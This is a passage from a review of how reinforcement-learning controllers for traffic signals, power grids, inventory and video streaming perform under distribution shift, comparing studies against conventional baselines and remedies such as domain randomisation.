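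If every flow in the morning column rises by 30%, the shares stay the same, so every logarithm is ln 1 = 0 and the divergence is zero. The divergence therefore doesn't detect a uniform rise in volume, even though such a rise can greatly lengthen queues. In the single-server queue used earlier for a toll booth, a 30% rise in load, from 70% to 91%, increases the mean number of vehicles from 2.3 to 10.

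### Travel times in five synthetic patterns

For the synthetic experiment, Taschin and colleagues generated 25 training scenarios from five base patterns. They changed the total traffic volume by up to 20% and then each movement by up to another 20%. Three of the test scenarios allowed an extra 15% of variation. In the other two, each movement's share of traffic stayed closer to training, but the total volume rose by 30%.

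The experiments compared MetaLight with two FRAP++ controllers trained in the ordinary way. One learned from scratch on the test scenario. The other, the unadapted controller, learned on scenario 1 and then ran unchanged on all five scenarios.

| Test scenario | Vehicles per hour | Trained for the scenario | MetaLight | Unadapted | Divergence from scenario 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,303 | 79 s | 97 s | 85 s | 0 |
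| 2 | 1,344 | 85 s | 96 s | 83 s | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1,314 | 96 s | 101 s | 106 s | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1,758 | 110 s | 116 s | 124 s | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1,691 | 147 s | 153 s | 245 s | 0.17 |

(The volumes and divergences come from a table in the paper whose caption describes the flows as base patterns for training. They are almost certainly the test scenarios, because the fourth and fifth are close to the second and third with every flow multiplied by 1.3.)

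MetaLight's travel times were between 4% and 22% longer than those of the controller trained for the scenario, but it adapted in about 2 minutes, while training from scratch took about 2 hours. Adaptation was therefore 60 times faster, although the paper's text gives the figure as 120. MetaLight also needs about two and a half hours of training beforehand, but an operator could reuse that training at many crossings.

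The unadapted controller did much worse in scenario 5, where its travel times were 66% longer than those of the specially trained controller. MetaLight avoided nearly all of this increase. In scenarios 1 and 2, however, MetaLight's travel times were 12 and 13 seconds longer than the unadapted controller's, so adaptation seems most useful as protection against extreme cases.

According to Taschin and colleagues, performance clearly worsens as divergence from the average training pattern grows. They report that MetaLight's results were steady up to a divergence of 0.12 and that its largest loss came at 0.209, in scenario 1. But MetaLight's losses in scenarios 2 and 4 differed, at 12% in one and 5% in the other, although the two scenarios have almost the same shares and so must be about equally far from training.

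The unadapted controller's results fit the claim even less well. Scenario 2 is the furthest from the traffic the controller learned on, yet the controller had no measurable loss there. Scenarios 3 and 5 are almost equally far away, but its loss was 10% in one and 66% in the other. These two scenarios differ mainly in the 30% rise in volume, which the divergence does not measure. The largest loss in the experiment therefore probably has more to do with volume than with turning shares, perhaps because the controller had never handled such long queues.

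Some of the smaller differences may be noise. If the description is right, both ordinary controllers learned on scenario 1, so they should have had the same travel time there. Their times differ by 6 seconds, or about 7%, which is more than MetaLight's loss in scenarios 3, 4 and 5. The table gives one travel time per case and doesn't show how much it would vary if the training were repeated.

### An ordinary day at one crossing in Utah

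Taschin and colleagues then used the Orem counts to train the controllers on variations of one period of the day and test them on other periods. Turning shares changed about as much between morning and evening as in the worst synthetic scenario (0.21 in both cases). A controller trained only on morning traffic would face a shift this large every working day.

The results for the evening peak are mixed. After training on the morning peak, the average travel time was 87 seconds with an ordinary controller that was adapted, 96 with MetaLight and 102 with the unadapted controller. After training on the midday traffic, the unadapted controller was best at 85 seconds, followed by the adapted one at 89 and MetaLight at 90. According to the text, the unadapted controller was best in both experiments, but in the table for the first experiment it has the longest travel time.

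It is also unclear what "adaptation" means for the ordinary controller here. In the synthetic experiment it meant training from scratch for the test scenario. If it meant the same in Utah, the adapted controller's travel time shouldn't depend on which period the other controllers trained on, but at midday it was 82 seconds in the first experiment and 62 in the second. The adapted controller may instead have trained on the original period and then received a few extra updates, in which case the Utah results contain no proper benchmark for shift loss.

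The midday and evening patterns are the closest pair by the paper's own measure, with a divergence of 0.08, although the paper attributes the poor evening results to the evening distribution being very different from the other two. The divergence from morning to midday is 0.16, and MetaLight handled that change well, with 68 seconds against 71 for the unadapted controller. (These figures use a midday total of 1,286 vehicles, the sum of the eight movements, rather than the paper's 1,251.) The evening differs more in volume, which is 53% higher than at midday and 60% higher than in the morning.

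Two of the same researchers, Tonguz and Taschin, have since acknowledged in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) that nobody can attribute a loss to changed shares without also considering total volume. They took an hour of traffic with 3,978 vehicles from another crossing in Orem and varied the shares and the volume separately. With volume held constant, the proportion of vehicles that got through fell as the shares moved away from those in training.

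The paper's new measure is the largest gap between the cumulative shares of the two patterns. The paper reports that a gap of just 0.02 can raise travel time by about 50%. The shares alone are unlikely to have this effect, because chance would produce gaps nearly as large between two hours with identical underlying traffic. The measure also leaves out volume. The experiments separate the effects of shares and volume, but they don't include a controller trained for the changed traffic, so they can't separate the loss caused by the shift from the loss caused by harder traffic conditions.

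### Why a few updates may not be enough

Taschin and colleagues suspect that MetaLight sometimes fails because of bootstrapping. Bootstrapping updates one Q estimate using another, so information about a reward propagates backwards one step at a time.

Suppose a traffic signal passes through four states, A, B, C and D, and the only reward is a penalty of −10 for a jam on reaching D. All estimates start at zero, and there is no discounting. The first full update adds the penalty to the estimate at C, the second to the estimate at B, and the third to the estimate at A. If decisions are ten seconds apart, the estimate for the state 30 seconds before the jam takes three updates to include the penalty. Real updates correct only part of the error, which slows this down, although a neural network also changes its estimates for similar states at the same time.

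Ordinary training includes so many updates that the delay hardly matters. Adaptation has only one to five, according to Taschin and colleagues, which may be too few if the right values in the new scenario are far from those in training.

To test this, they trained versions of MetaLight with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 adaptation steps and ran them on six scenarios from the original study. Travel times improved slightly up to three steps and then got worse. They think the improvement partly confirms the explanation, and the later decline suggests that too many steps destroy the policy. They propose smaller steps or limits on how far the policy can move.

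The early improvement fits their explanation, but almost any account of learning would predict some benefit from more updates. The test also left out the synthetic scenarios where MetaLight had done badly, so it doesn't show that extra steps would have helped there. In the procedure of Zang and colleagues, the program adjusts the controller after every ten-second interaction, or 360 times in a simulated hour. If "one to five" refers to updates per interaction, rewards had far more opportunity to spread than the explanation assumes.

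All four authors list an affiliation with Virtual Traffic Lights, a traffic-signal company. It isn't obvious which result would suit the company, since it could gain from confidence in learned signals or from doubts about a rival method. The lack of a conventional controller in their results is a more serious limitation, because a city can't judge, even from a loss of 66%, whether its present signals would have coped better.

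### Learned controllers that held up under other demand

Three studies from 2026 do include conventional controllers, and their results are more favourable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a single intersection with the eight-phase structure of American signals. Its baseline is actuated control, with timings optimised separately for each test pattern using the engineering program Synchro. The comparison is demanding because only the conventional controller gets settings designed for the new traffic.

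One model was trained on a single demand pattern, A, and another on three patterns, A, B and C. On pattern A, both reduced average delay by 11% to 32% compared with actuated control, depending on the movement. These are the study's headline figures, but they describe a traffic pattern that both models had been trained on.

Pattern D was the hardest test of transfer. Kwesiga and colleagues measured its dissimilarity from A as 0.603, on an image-comparison scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 1. The single-pattern model caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight or turning left. The three-pattern model beat actuated control on most movements but was slightly worse on two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour. On pattern E, much closer to A at 0.216, both models beat actuated control on most movements.

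Training on several patterns therefore helped and had only small drawbacks. The three-pattern model took about 1,250 simulated hours to settle, compared with fewer than 500 for the other model, and did almost as well on pattern A. However, the figure of 0.603 overstates how far the three-pattern model had to generalise, because pattern D is only 0.349 from pattern B, which it had trained on. Kwesiga and colleagues also kept demand between 50% and 105% of capacity because, outside this range, minimum or maximum green times largely determine what any controller does.

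Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, simulated five neighbouring crossings on a road in Taoyuan, Taiwan, and varied the turning flows during training. At the start of each training run, they multiplied the share of each movement by a random factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, then rescaled the shares to add up to one. For example, shares of 20%, 70% and 10% with factors of 1.3, 0.9 and 1 become about 26%, 64% and 10%.

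They reason that a controller that always meets the same shares can do well by memorising a timetable, such as switching every 15 seconds, and ignoring the traffic. Random shares make a timetable unreliable, so the controller has to respond to what it observes. They did not vary total volume because heavier traffic lowers the reward even when the policy is good, which can mislead training.

All the controllers trained on peak traffic of about 4,800 vehicles an hour and were then tried on off-peak traffic of about 1,800. The baselines were a fixed-time plan optimised for continuous green along the road and MaxPressure, a rule that favours movements with many vehicles waiting and room for them beyond the junction. These are the average travel times for the versions in which each controller observes its own crossing and the neighbouring ones:

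| Controller | Peak | Off-peak |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 384 s | 129 s |
| MaxPressure | 266 s | 127 s |
| Learned, constant turning shares | 250 s | 130 s |
| Learned, random turning shares | 231 s | 124 s |

When trained with constant shares, the learned controller went from beating both baselines to losing to both. Its travel time still nearly halved, because light traffic is easier for every controller, so raw performance alone would hide the effect of shift. Huang and colleagues call the degradation significant, but the controller was only 1 second slower than the fixed-time plan and less than 4 seconds slower than MaxPressure. When trained with random shares, it beat both again, although its average waiting time at the peak rose from 215 to 231 seconds. ELAN Microelectronics, which employs three of the authors, helped to fund the work.

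Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, simulated a crossing in Kuwait City from real hourly traffic counts and trained a controller to choose the length of each green. Without retraining, the controller kept average delay 26% lower than actuated control did when volume fell by 15%, and 37% lower when volume rose by 15%. A controller trained on weekdays outperformed actuated control by 25% on Fridays and 34% on Saturdays, even though Friday prayers give the weekend a different daily traffic pattern.

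The actuated baseline in the Kuwait study was weaker than the one in the study by Kwesiga and colleagues. Alsaqabi's baseline sets the length of each green in advance, in proportion to the queue it will serve, and ignores queues on the other roads. Actuated signals on real streets usually end a green when vehicles stop arriving, so some of the reported advantage may come from the baseline's design.

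Results for larger networks are harder to interpret. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) describes controllers trained on eleven demand patterns in turn, on a grid of 25 crossings. One controller's queue averaged 95 vehicles over all the test patterns but reached 250 in the worst, which was a pattern from its own training. Further training that concentrated on difficult patterns cut the worst average queue to 34. Most of the 250-vehicle queue was therefore due to poor control of a familiar demand pattern, not unavoidable congestion. The comparison included no conventional controller, so the results don't show whether an operator should have preferred one.

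| Study | Change from training to test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taschin and colleagues, synthetic traffic | Different turning shares, or 30% more volume | Learned controller trained for the test traffic | MetaLight 4–22% slower; unadapted controller up to 66% slower |
| Kwesiga and colleagues | New demand patterns, at 50–105% of capacity | Actuated control optimised for the test traffic | Three-pattern model mostly better; single-pattern model worse on some main movements of pattern D |
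| Huang and colleagues | About 60% less volume | Fixed-time plan and MaxPressure | Slightly worse with constant turning shares in training, slightly better with random ones |
| Alsaqabi | 15% more or less volume; weekday to weekend | Fixed-time and simplified actuated control | 25–37% less delay than actuated control |

These shifts cannot be compared on a single scale, because each study measures distance differently or reports only volumes. Differences in the size of the shift do not fully explain why some studies had favourable results. The volume change in Taoyuan was larger than any in the synthetic experiment, but it was towards lighter traffic, where a poor decision does little harm. The 66% loss occurred in heavier traffic, with a controller trained on only one pattern. In Kuwait, a 15% rise did not harm a controller trained on whole days, including quiet and busy hours.

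The studies also measure different things. Taschin and colleagues estimate how much performance a learned controller loses by not having trained on the new traffic, while the three studies with conventional baselines test whether it is still worth using. Kwesiga and colleagues, for example, didn't train a model specifically for pattern D, so the three-pattern model's shift loss on that pattern is unknown. All these experiments assume working detectors and unchanged driving behaviour, which Al Rafi and colleagues vary while holding demand constant.

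## Simulation experiments on power grids, supply chains and communication networks

In simulations, unfamiliar traffic causes a controller at an intersection to keep drivers waiting longer, while a poor decision on a power grid can cause a blackout that ends the run. Most grid studies therefore measure how long the controller keeps the power on.

### Redirecting power on a simulated grid

In the standard simulations, each substation has two busbars, which are conductors that join whatever is attached to them. Power flows between the lines, generators and consumers on the same busbar, but not from one busbar to the other. Moving the end of a line to the other busbar, which engineers call topology control, changes the paths open to the current and can relieve an overloaded line. A bad move overloads a different line. If the overload lasts, that line disconnects, its load shifts to other lines,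 and they may fail too.

RTE created the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions to interest machine-learning researchers in this problem. The first, in 2019, used a grid with 14 substations, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder competition from 2020, based on a standard model with 118 substations. Each entry had to run the grid for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. For each week, it scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a controller that does nothing, and 80 for surviving to the end, with up to 20 more points for cutting costs.

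One of the two tracks, called adaptability, tested distribution shift. The training data came from five energy mixes with 10% to 30% renewable power, and the test used mixes that the entrants had not seen. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won with a learned controller that scored 51. The runner-up scored 49 without machine learning. Its program tried up to 200 preselected switching actions in the simulator and took one that worked. All ten leading entries simulated an action before carrying it out.

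The pattern of failures is weaker evidence of the effect of distribution shift than it appears. The test mixes contained 17%, 22%, 27% and 32% renewables. For each week at 17% or 22%, at least one entry completed the week, but in seven of the weeks at 27% or 32%, every entry failed. Only the 32% mix lies outside the training range, so extrapolation can't explain the failures at 27%. Variable wind and solar output makes the grid harder for any controller to run, and nobody trained a controller on the 32% mix to find out how many of the blackouts at that share were avoidable.

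Another entry scored ten points lower on the organisers' final test data than on their validation data, although both came from the same distribution. The team had overfitted its controller to the validation weeks. A drop in score on new data therefore does not by itself show that conditions have changed.

### Outages that the training data lacked

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, trained a neural network to copy two rule-based experts on the 14-substation grid. Two of the three work for the Dutch grid operator TenneT. Both experts do nothing while every line is below 97% of its limit. Above that, the greedy rule simulates every available action and takes the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load. The N-1 rule also simulates what would happen after each action if one further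 line failed, and picks the action with the mildest worst case. ("N-1" is the engineers' term for a grid that can lose any one component and keep working.)

The training data covered the intact grid and the grid with one of six lines out of service all day. In the test, one of the same six lines, chosen at random, failed for four hours twice a day. The training data therefore included every grid configuration in the test, but no sudden changes between them.

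The share of days the learned controller completed fell from 96.3% without outages to 86.3% with them. The greedy rule, which involves no training, fell further, from 99.7% to 81.8%, and the N-1 rule fell from 100% to 92.4%. Most of the learned controller's ten-point drop could therefore reflect a harder task. The study did not include a controller trained on random outages, so how much of the drop came from distribution shift is unknown. With outages, switching to the learned controller would have helped an operator using the greedy rule but hurt one using the N-1 rule.

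The learned controller's main advantage was speed. It took 0.6 milliseconds per decision, while the N-1 rule took 4.7 seconds. A hybrid checked the learned controller's choice in the simulator and switched to the N-1 rule when a line exceeded its limit. It completed 95.2% of days and took 93 milliseconds per decision on average. De Jong and colleagues were surprised that it outperformed the controllers it learned from. They suspect that the learned controller's bias towards common actions helped, because an action that suits many situations tends to be robust.

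In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) tested controllers on outages of two lines that had always worked in the training data. They also trained a separate controller on records with those two lines out, as a benchmark for measuring shift loss. Their controllers are graph neural networks, which take the grid's connections into account.

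| Controller | No outages | Outages on familiar lines | Outages on unfamiliar lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 59.8% | 46.6% | 54.2% |
| Greedy rule | 99.7% | 81.8% | 86.3% |
| N-1 rule | 100% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Plain network | 96.3% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Graph network | 96.7% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Graph network trained on those outages | – | – | 92.7% |

(The figures are percentages of days completed.)

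The graph network did as well on unfamiliar lines as on familiar ones, so a before-and-after comparison would show no effect of shift. But the network trained for those outages completed 92.7% of days, which puts the shift loss at 4.7 percentage points. The raw results hide this loss because the two unfamiliar outages were milder, as the scores of the greedy rule and of doing nothing show. At the toll booth, by contrast, harder conditions look like shift loss. Some of the 4.7 points may reflect specialisation, since the benchmark network had only two kinds of outage to learn. When both graph networks were combined with the N-1 rule, the gap narrowed to 3.1 points.

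Unfamiliar outages reduced the plain network's accuracy in copying the expert much more than they reduced its performance. It chose the expert's action in 76.6% of cases with familiar outages and 34.7% with unfamiliar ones, yet it completed almost as many days with the unfamiliar ones. De Jong and colleagues think this is because several actions often work equally well and a few difficult days produce many of the unusual situations. In the DAgger bound, the harm u from a typical mistake is small here, although a rare mistake still causes a blackout.

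### Large grids are hard without any shift

When training and test conditions match, controllers have little left to gain on the 14-substation grid. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, combined a neural network with a search program that tries sequences of actions in the simulator before choosing one. This combination kept the grid running for an average of 98.4% of a 28-day period across the scenarios, compared with 91.8% for a strong RL controller without search and 10.5% for doing nothing.

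Marchesini and colleagues found that RL controllers did much worse on larger grids. They ran widely used RL methods for up to 48 hours of computing on each task and measured what share of a month the grid survived. The best result was 0.99 with 14 substations, but only 0.29, or about nine days, with 36 or 118. On a 118-substation version with scheduled maintenance and no surprise outages, the best result was 0.19. These controllers failed in the environments they had trained in, so distribution shift can't be the reason.

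The methods were off-the-shelf, and controllers built specifically for grids do better. Successful grid controllers usually depart from pure RL by cutting down the list of actions beforehand and searching in a simulator at decision time (*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, 2026). In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), one such controller, which could also adjust power stations, survived 82% of the time on the 2022 competition grid, against 75% for a program that only adjusted power stations, and cut the cost of those adjustments by 60%. The paper predicts smaller savings on real grids, partly because simulated grids differ from real ones and partly because operators prefer to limit how often they switch equipment.

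Some recent results give only weak evidence that controllers transfer easily between grids. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a controller that was trained on a grid with 14 substations and then ran a much larger one without retraining. It survived all 200 steps on average, but at five minutes a step, that is less than 17 hours. Versions that lacked the safety shield, the hierarchy or both also survived all 200 steps, so the test was too easy to show what made the transfer work. In the related task of predicting power flows, *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) describes transfer from small networks to larger ones as an open problem.

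Searching in a simulator also introduces its own sim-to-real gap. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) is tested on a benchmark with unannounced regional outages, but its look-ahead simulation omits random outages. A plan can therefore look safe in the look-ahead and fail when a line goes down.

### Orders that pass through several warehouses

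In a supply chain with several stages, a shop might order from a regional warehouse, which orders from a central one, which orders from a factory. Each company sees only the orders from the stage below unless the companies share data. Each delivery arrives after a delay called the lead time.

Small changes in demand can grow as they pass up a supply chain, which Kotecha and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Leveraging Graph Neural Networks and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control*, call the bullwhip effect. In the earlier example, sales rose from 10 units to 12 and the warehouse ordered 32. Suppose the warehouse's supplier also keeps ten days of sales in stock and treats the rise as permanent. It raises its stock target from 100 units to 320 and orders 252, of which 32 replace what it shipped and 220 bring its stock up to the new target. A learned controller at the factory could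 then receive orders far outside its training data, even though shoppers are buying only slightly more.

The usual baselines are the base-stock rule and the (s, S) rule, which waits until stock on hand plus stock on order falls to s, then orders enough to bring the total up to S. The (s, S) rule makes sense when every order has a fixed cost, such as a lorry journey. Both rules also lose performance under distribution shift. Suppose a warehouse sells 10 units a day on average, with Poisson variation, and deliveries take 7 days. Its base-stock target has to cover 8 days of sales, or 80 units, plus about 15 more to have enough on 95% of days. If deliveries start to take 21 days, the target should be about 244. If the warehouse kept its target at 95 and customers waited for their orders, it would have about 125 unfilled orders on an average day. Anyone who knows the new lead time can correct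 this by recalculating the target, whereas a learned policy may need retraining unless its training already included long lead times.

*Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand* (Haines and L., 2026) compares an (s, S) rule with two learned policies, one with a memory and one that sees only a fixed window of recent information. Average demand switches between high and low, and the controller is not told when. The policy with memory beat the (s, S) rule at every lead time. It matched the fixed-window policy when deliveries were immediate and was 2.17 times as good at a lead time of ten.

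Memory helps because a single day of high sales could be chance, while a run of them suggests that the average has changed. This probably doesn't fully explain the large advantage, though. Haines and L. found that the network stored mainly the current level of demand when lead times were short, but mainly the state of orders on the way when they were long. An (s, S) rule counts those orders by definition. The training environment also included the switches, so the experiment shows that a learned policy can adapt to changes included in its training, but not what happens when demand rises to a level that never occurred there.

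When demand patterns are constant, learned policies can beat even well-informed rules. Maggiar and colleagues gave their base-stock rules the true probability distribution of demand for each product, but their learned policies did better without this information when customers left rather than wait for stock. A simple base-stock rule treats a unit on the shelf and a unit due next week as equivalent, which is costly when customers won't wait. The learned policies' advantage doesn't come from adapting to change, and an operator could lose it if conditions shifted. *DeepStock* describes the record of deep RL in inventory control as mixed.

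Conventional rules can adapt as well. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) describes a base-stock rule that monitors demand for changes and then learns a new target. It learns efficiently because the costs of other targets can be calculated from recorded demand, without trying each one. This rule would be a fairer baseline for a policy with memory than an (s, S) rule with fixed settings.

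*gym-invmgmt* (2026), which offers a common test environment, warns that a rule suited to steady demand and short lead times may fail after a demand shock or a change in the network's structure. It also warns that a method can look strong in one simulator because of assumptions that another does not make, such as how much the controller can see. *Iterative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses four network structures and three kinds of lead time: fixed at one period, random between one and five periods, and drawn from real data. Training a policy in one of these settings and testing it in another, alongside a base-stock rule retuned for each, would directly measure the performance lost to the shift.

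### Video on unfamiliar connections

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. The player chooses a bitrate for the next chunk, and finished downloads wait in a buffer until the viewer reaches them. If the buffer runs empty, the picture freezes. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score a session as

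Σ Rₙ − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|,

where Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, Tₙ is the time the picture froze while the player was waiting for it, and μ sets how much freezing counts. The last term penalises jumps in quality.

The experiment compared Pensieve, an RL controller from 2017, with a baseline that chose the video bitrate according to how full the buffer was. Two datasets contained connection speeds recorded on a 3G network in Norway and a 4G network in Belgium, and four more contained speeds drawn at random from fixed distributions. Training a separate Pensieve model on each dataset and testing it on all six gave 6 tests in which the training and test data matched and 30 in which they did not.

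Pensieve beat the buffer rule in all six matched tests but usually lost to it in the others, sometimes doing worse than a program that picked bitrates at random. Rotman (2023), in *Tackling Deployability Challenges in ML-Powered Networks*, singles out the model trained on Belgian data, which lost to the buffer rule on every other dataset shown and to random choice on three of them, including the Norwegian one.

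On the Norwegian data, the Pensieve model trained on Belgian data did worse than both the buffer rule and random choice. Harder conditions can't explain this, because a Pensieve model trained on the Norwegian data beat the buffer rule there. The loss from distribution shift was therefore larger than the advantage of learning over the buffer rule. Of the simulation results so far, this is the clearest case in which shift alone would reverse an operator's choice between the two.

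The scoring rule may explain how a controller can do worse than chance. Suppose a connection carries 1 megabit per second and the player requests a four-second chunk at 4 megabits per second. The download takes 16 seconds, so with four seconds of video in the buffer the picture freezes for 12 seconds. If μ is 4, the chunk scores 4 − 48 = −44, while the same chunk at 1 megabit per second would score 1. The Belgian connections were probably faster than the Norwegian ones, and a policy that had learned to choose bitrates suited to fast downloads could make this mistake repeatedly, while random choice would pick a low bitrate some of the time.

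The 30 mismatched tests provide narrower evidence than their number suggests. Only two use real data for both training and testing, one training on Belgian data and testing on Norwegian data, and the other doing the reverse. In the synthetic datasets, each speed is independent of the one before, whereas real connections tend to stay good or bad for a while. All the tests used the same video. The experiment shows that Pensieve can fail badly on unfamiliar connections, but it does not measure how often this happens to real viewers.

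Learned controllers also had trouble on satellite internet. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) tested Pensieve and two other learned controllers, which chose video bitrates on Starlink connections. Between 34% and 44% of their sessions had severe problems, and Pensieve did worst. In the worst 5% of Pensieve's sessions, the picture froze for an average of about 160 seconds. Adding a rule-based check, which overrode only the requests that broke a safety rule, reduced the share of severe sessions to between 8% and 11%. Most of the severe problems were therefore avoidable on the same connections, though some might not have been, because Starlink is difficult for any controller. Without a model trained on Starlink data, it is harder to say whether the problems came from distribution shift or from a weakness the controllers also had in training.

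Congestion control, the choice of how much data to have in transit, must work across an even wider range of conditions. A path that carries 10 megabits per second with a round trip of 40 milliseconds is full with about 33 packets of 1,500 bytes in transit. A path with 100 megabits per second and 200 milliseconds is full with about 1,670. A learned controller trained only on paths like the first would have to choose a window 50 times larger than any it had needed in training. CUBIC reaches the larger window by increasing its window until it detects congestion. Rotman describes the same pattern for learned congestion control as for video, with excellent results on familiar networks and worse results on others, but gives no figures.

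A communication network can also degrade the performance of a controller that only uses it to send and receive data. Purves and Liò (2026), in *CALF*, trained policies with instant communication on two tasks, balancing a pole and finding a way through a grid. Realistic delays and lost messages reduced performance by 40% to 80%, and irregular delays did more harm than constant ones. These are toy tasks, but a signal or power-grid controller that receives its measurements over a wireless link would face the same kind of shift in observations.

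### Following performance over time

Nearly all the results above are averages over a test period. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that averaging can hide the effect of a shift that worsens over time. They imagine three controllers with the same average return of 10. The first stays level, the second declines slowly, and the third starts highest and ends lowest. An operator who saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer one to another.

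Their proposal has two versions. If the experimenter can decide when the shift starts, the runs with and without a shift, described earlier, use identical random numbers, and the shift begins halfway through one of them. The effect is the difference in differences:

effect = (after − before, with shift) − (after − before, without shift).

Suppose a grid controller completes 96% of days in the first half of two runs. In the second half, it completes 86% in the run with new outages and 95% in the run without them. The effect of the outages is −10 − (−1) = −9 percentage points. Subtracting the change in the run without new outages removes any change that would have happened anyway. Fujimoto and colleagues also plot the effect at each point in time and its running total, which shows whether the controller recovers.

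When nobody controls the shift, as when a controller is in service, they fit a trend to the recorded performance and extend it. Their default method, Holt's damped trend, makes each step of the forecast smaller than the last. With performance at 80, a trend of −1 a week and a damping factor of 0.9, the forecast falls by 0.9 in the first week and 0.81 in the second, and eventually levels off at 71. They draw an interval around each forecast that should contain 99% of future results. They regard one controller as significantly better than another only if its forecast is higher and the intervals don't overlap.

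Tests of this method used video games and cooperative games, not infrastructure, but the 2020 grid competition shows why it could be useful. In the track with line failures, there were nine weeks in which every entry failed, almost all of them in winter, when consumption is higher. An operator who introduced one of these controllers in spring might see months of good results first. A trend fitted to those months would not predict the winter failures, so the method is better at detecting gradual decline than seasonal or sudden change.

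A controller's performance can also decline over time because conditions get harder, so the plot should include a conventional controller and one trained for the new conditions. With these baselines, the plot would show when distribution shift starts to reduce performance and how fast the loss grows.

### Speed, cost of error and a rule to fall back on

The three kinds of network leave very different amounts of room for a controller to be wrong.

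| Network | Time between decisions | Result of a bad decision | Conventional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 5 minutes in the simulations | Overload, possibly a blackout | Greedy or N-1 simulation |
| Supply chain | Often a day | Empty shelves or surplus stock | Base-stock or (s, S) rule |
| Video streaming | A few seconds | A frozen or blurred picture | Buffer rule |
| Congestion control | Milliseconds | Slow transfers, also for other users | CUBIC |

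Grid controllers have five minutes to act, which is long enough to simulate a list of possible actions, and they gain a lot from doing so. The N-1 rule took 4.7 seconds on a grid with 14 substations, but the number of actions and possible failures grows quickly on a grid with thousands. A congestion controller in a communication network has no time for such a search and must use a quick formula or a small neural network.

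The harm an error can do also determines where engineers can look for shift. A video service can try a new bitrate policy on real viewers, because the worst likely outcome is a frozen picture for some of them. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that trials on real power systems are fairly rare and mostly confined to low-risk uses such as managing energy in buildings. It adds that a controller that respects every limit in theory may still break one in service, because the model differs from the real grid. In stock control, each mistake does little harm but can take weeks to show. With a lead time of 21 days, an order that is too small today leaves the shelf empty three weeks later, and by then the controller may have repeated the error 20 times.

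All three fields have conventional rules that worked at least moderately well in unfamiliar conditions, but the rules are not equally safe. The buffer rule for video streaming doesn't forecast the connection, so it can't be misled by a forecast that a change of network has made wrong. A base-stock target depends on estimates of demand and lead time, and becomes outdated when they do. On the grid, doing nothing is the obvious cautious choice, but it failed on 40% of days in de Jong and colleagues' simulations even without outages. The N-1 rule did much better, but still failed on about 7% of days when lines failed at random. A grid operator who stops trusting a learned controller therefore needs a capable replacement within minutes, whereas a video player can switch to the buffer rule at the next chunk.

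## Controlled comparisons of remedies applied in training

Engineers usually don't know in advance what conditions a controller will meet, so they can't avoid shift loss by training for exactly those conditions. Most remedies instead either prepare the controller for a range of possible conditions or use a little data from the real network to work out what is different there.

### Preparing for many conditions or for the worst

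Domain randomisation draws new conditions ξ at random before each simulator run in training, such as how quickly drivers accelerate or which detectors work. The policy π is trained to maximise the average return J(π, ξ) over all the draws. The random turning shares that Huang and colleagues used in Taoyuan are an example.

Adversarial training looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return, the π that maximises the minimum of J(π, ξ) over ξ. An opponent, which can be a second learning program or a fixed rule, picks conditions that lower the current policy's return, and the policy trains on them. The study of 25 simulated crossings used a related method, extra training on difficult demand patterns.

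The two methods can favour different controllers. Suppose controller A averages 80 seconds per trip on clear days and 200 in snow, while B averages 100 and 130. If it snows on one day in ten, A averages 92 seconds overall and B 103, so domain randomisation favours A. Adversarial training favours B because its worst case is 70 seconds shorter, although B adds an average of 20 seconds per trip on clear days.

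Both methods depend on which conditions engineers think to include. They also produce a policy that compromises between those conditions if the controller can't tell which ones it is in. A policy with memory can do better, as it did in the stock-control experiment by Haines and L.

*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020), an early study on power grids, trained controllers against an opponent that followed a fixed rule to disconnect lines while the controller was running the grid. Some controllers trained against such an opponent began to act preventively, keeping the grid in a state that could survive the next attack. In the later experiments by de Jong and colleagues, training on the outages used in the test made a learned controller perform almost as well as the N-1 rule.

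### Estimating what has changed

A controller with faulty detectors could learn to ignore the faults or try to correct them. In the first approach, engineers train an encoder, a neural network that condenses the detector readings into a short list of numbers. Ideally, the encoder gives nearly the same numbers for clean and corrupted versions of the same reading, and the policy receives only these numbers. In the second approach, a similar network estimates the true readings. It might estimate the queue behind a dead detector from the queue in the next lane. The policy then uses the estimates as if every detector were working.

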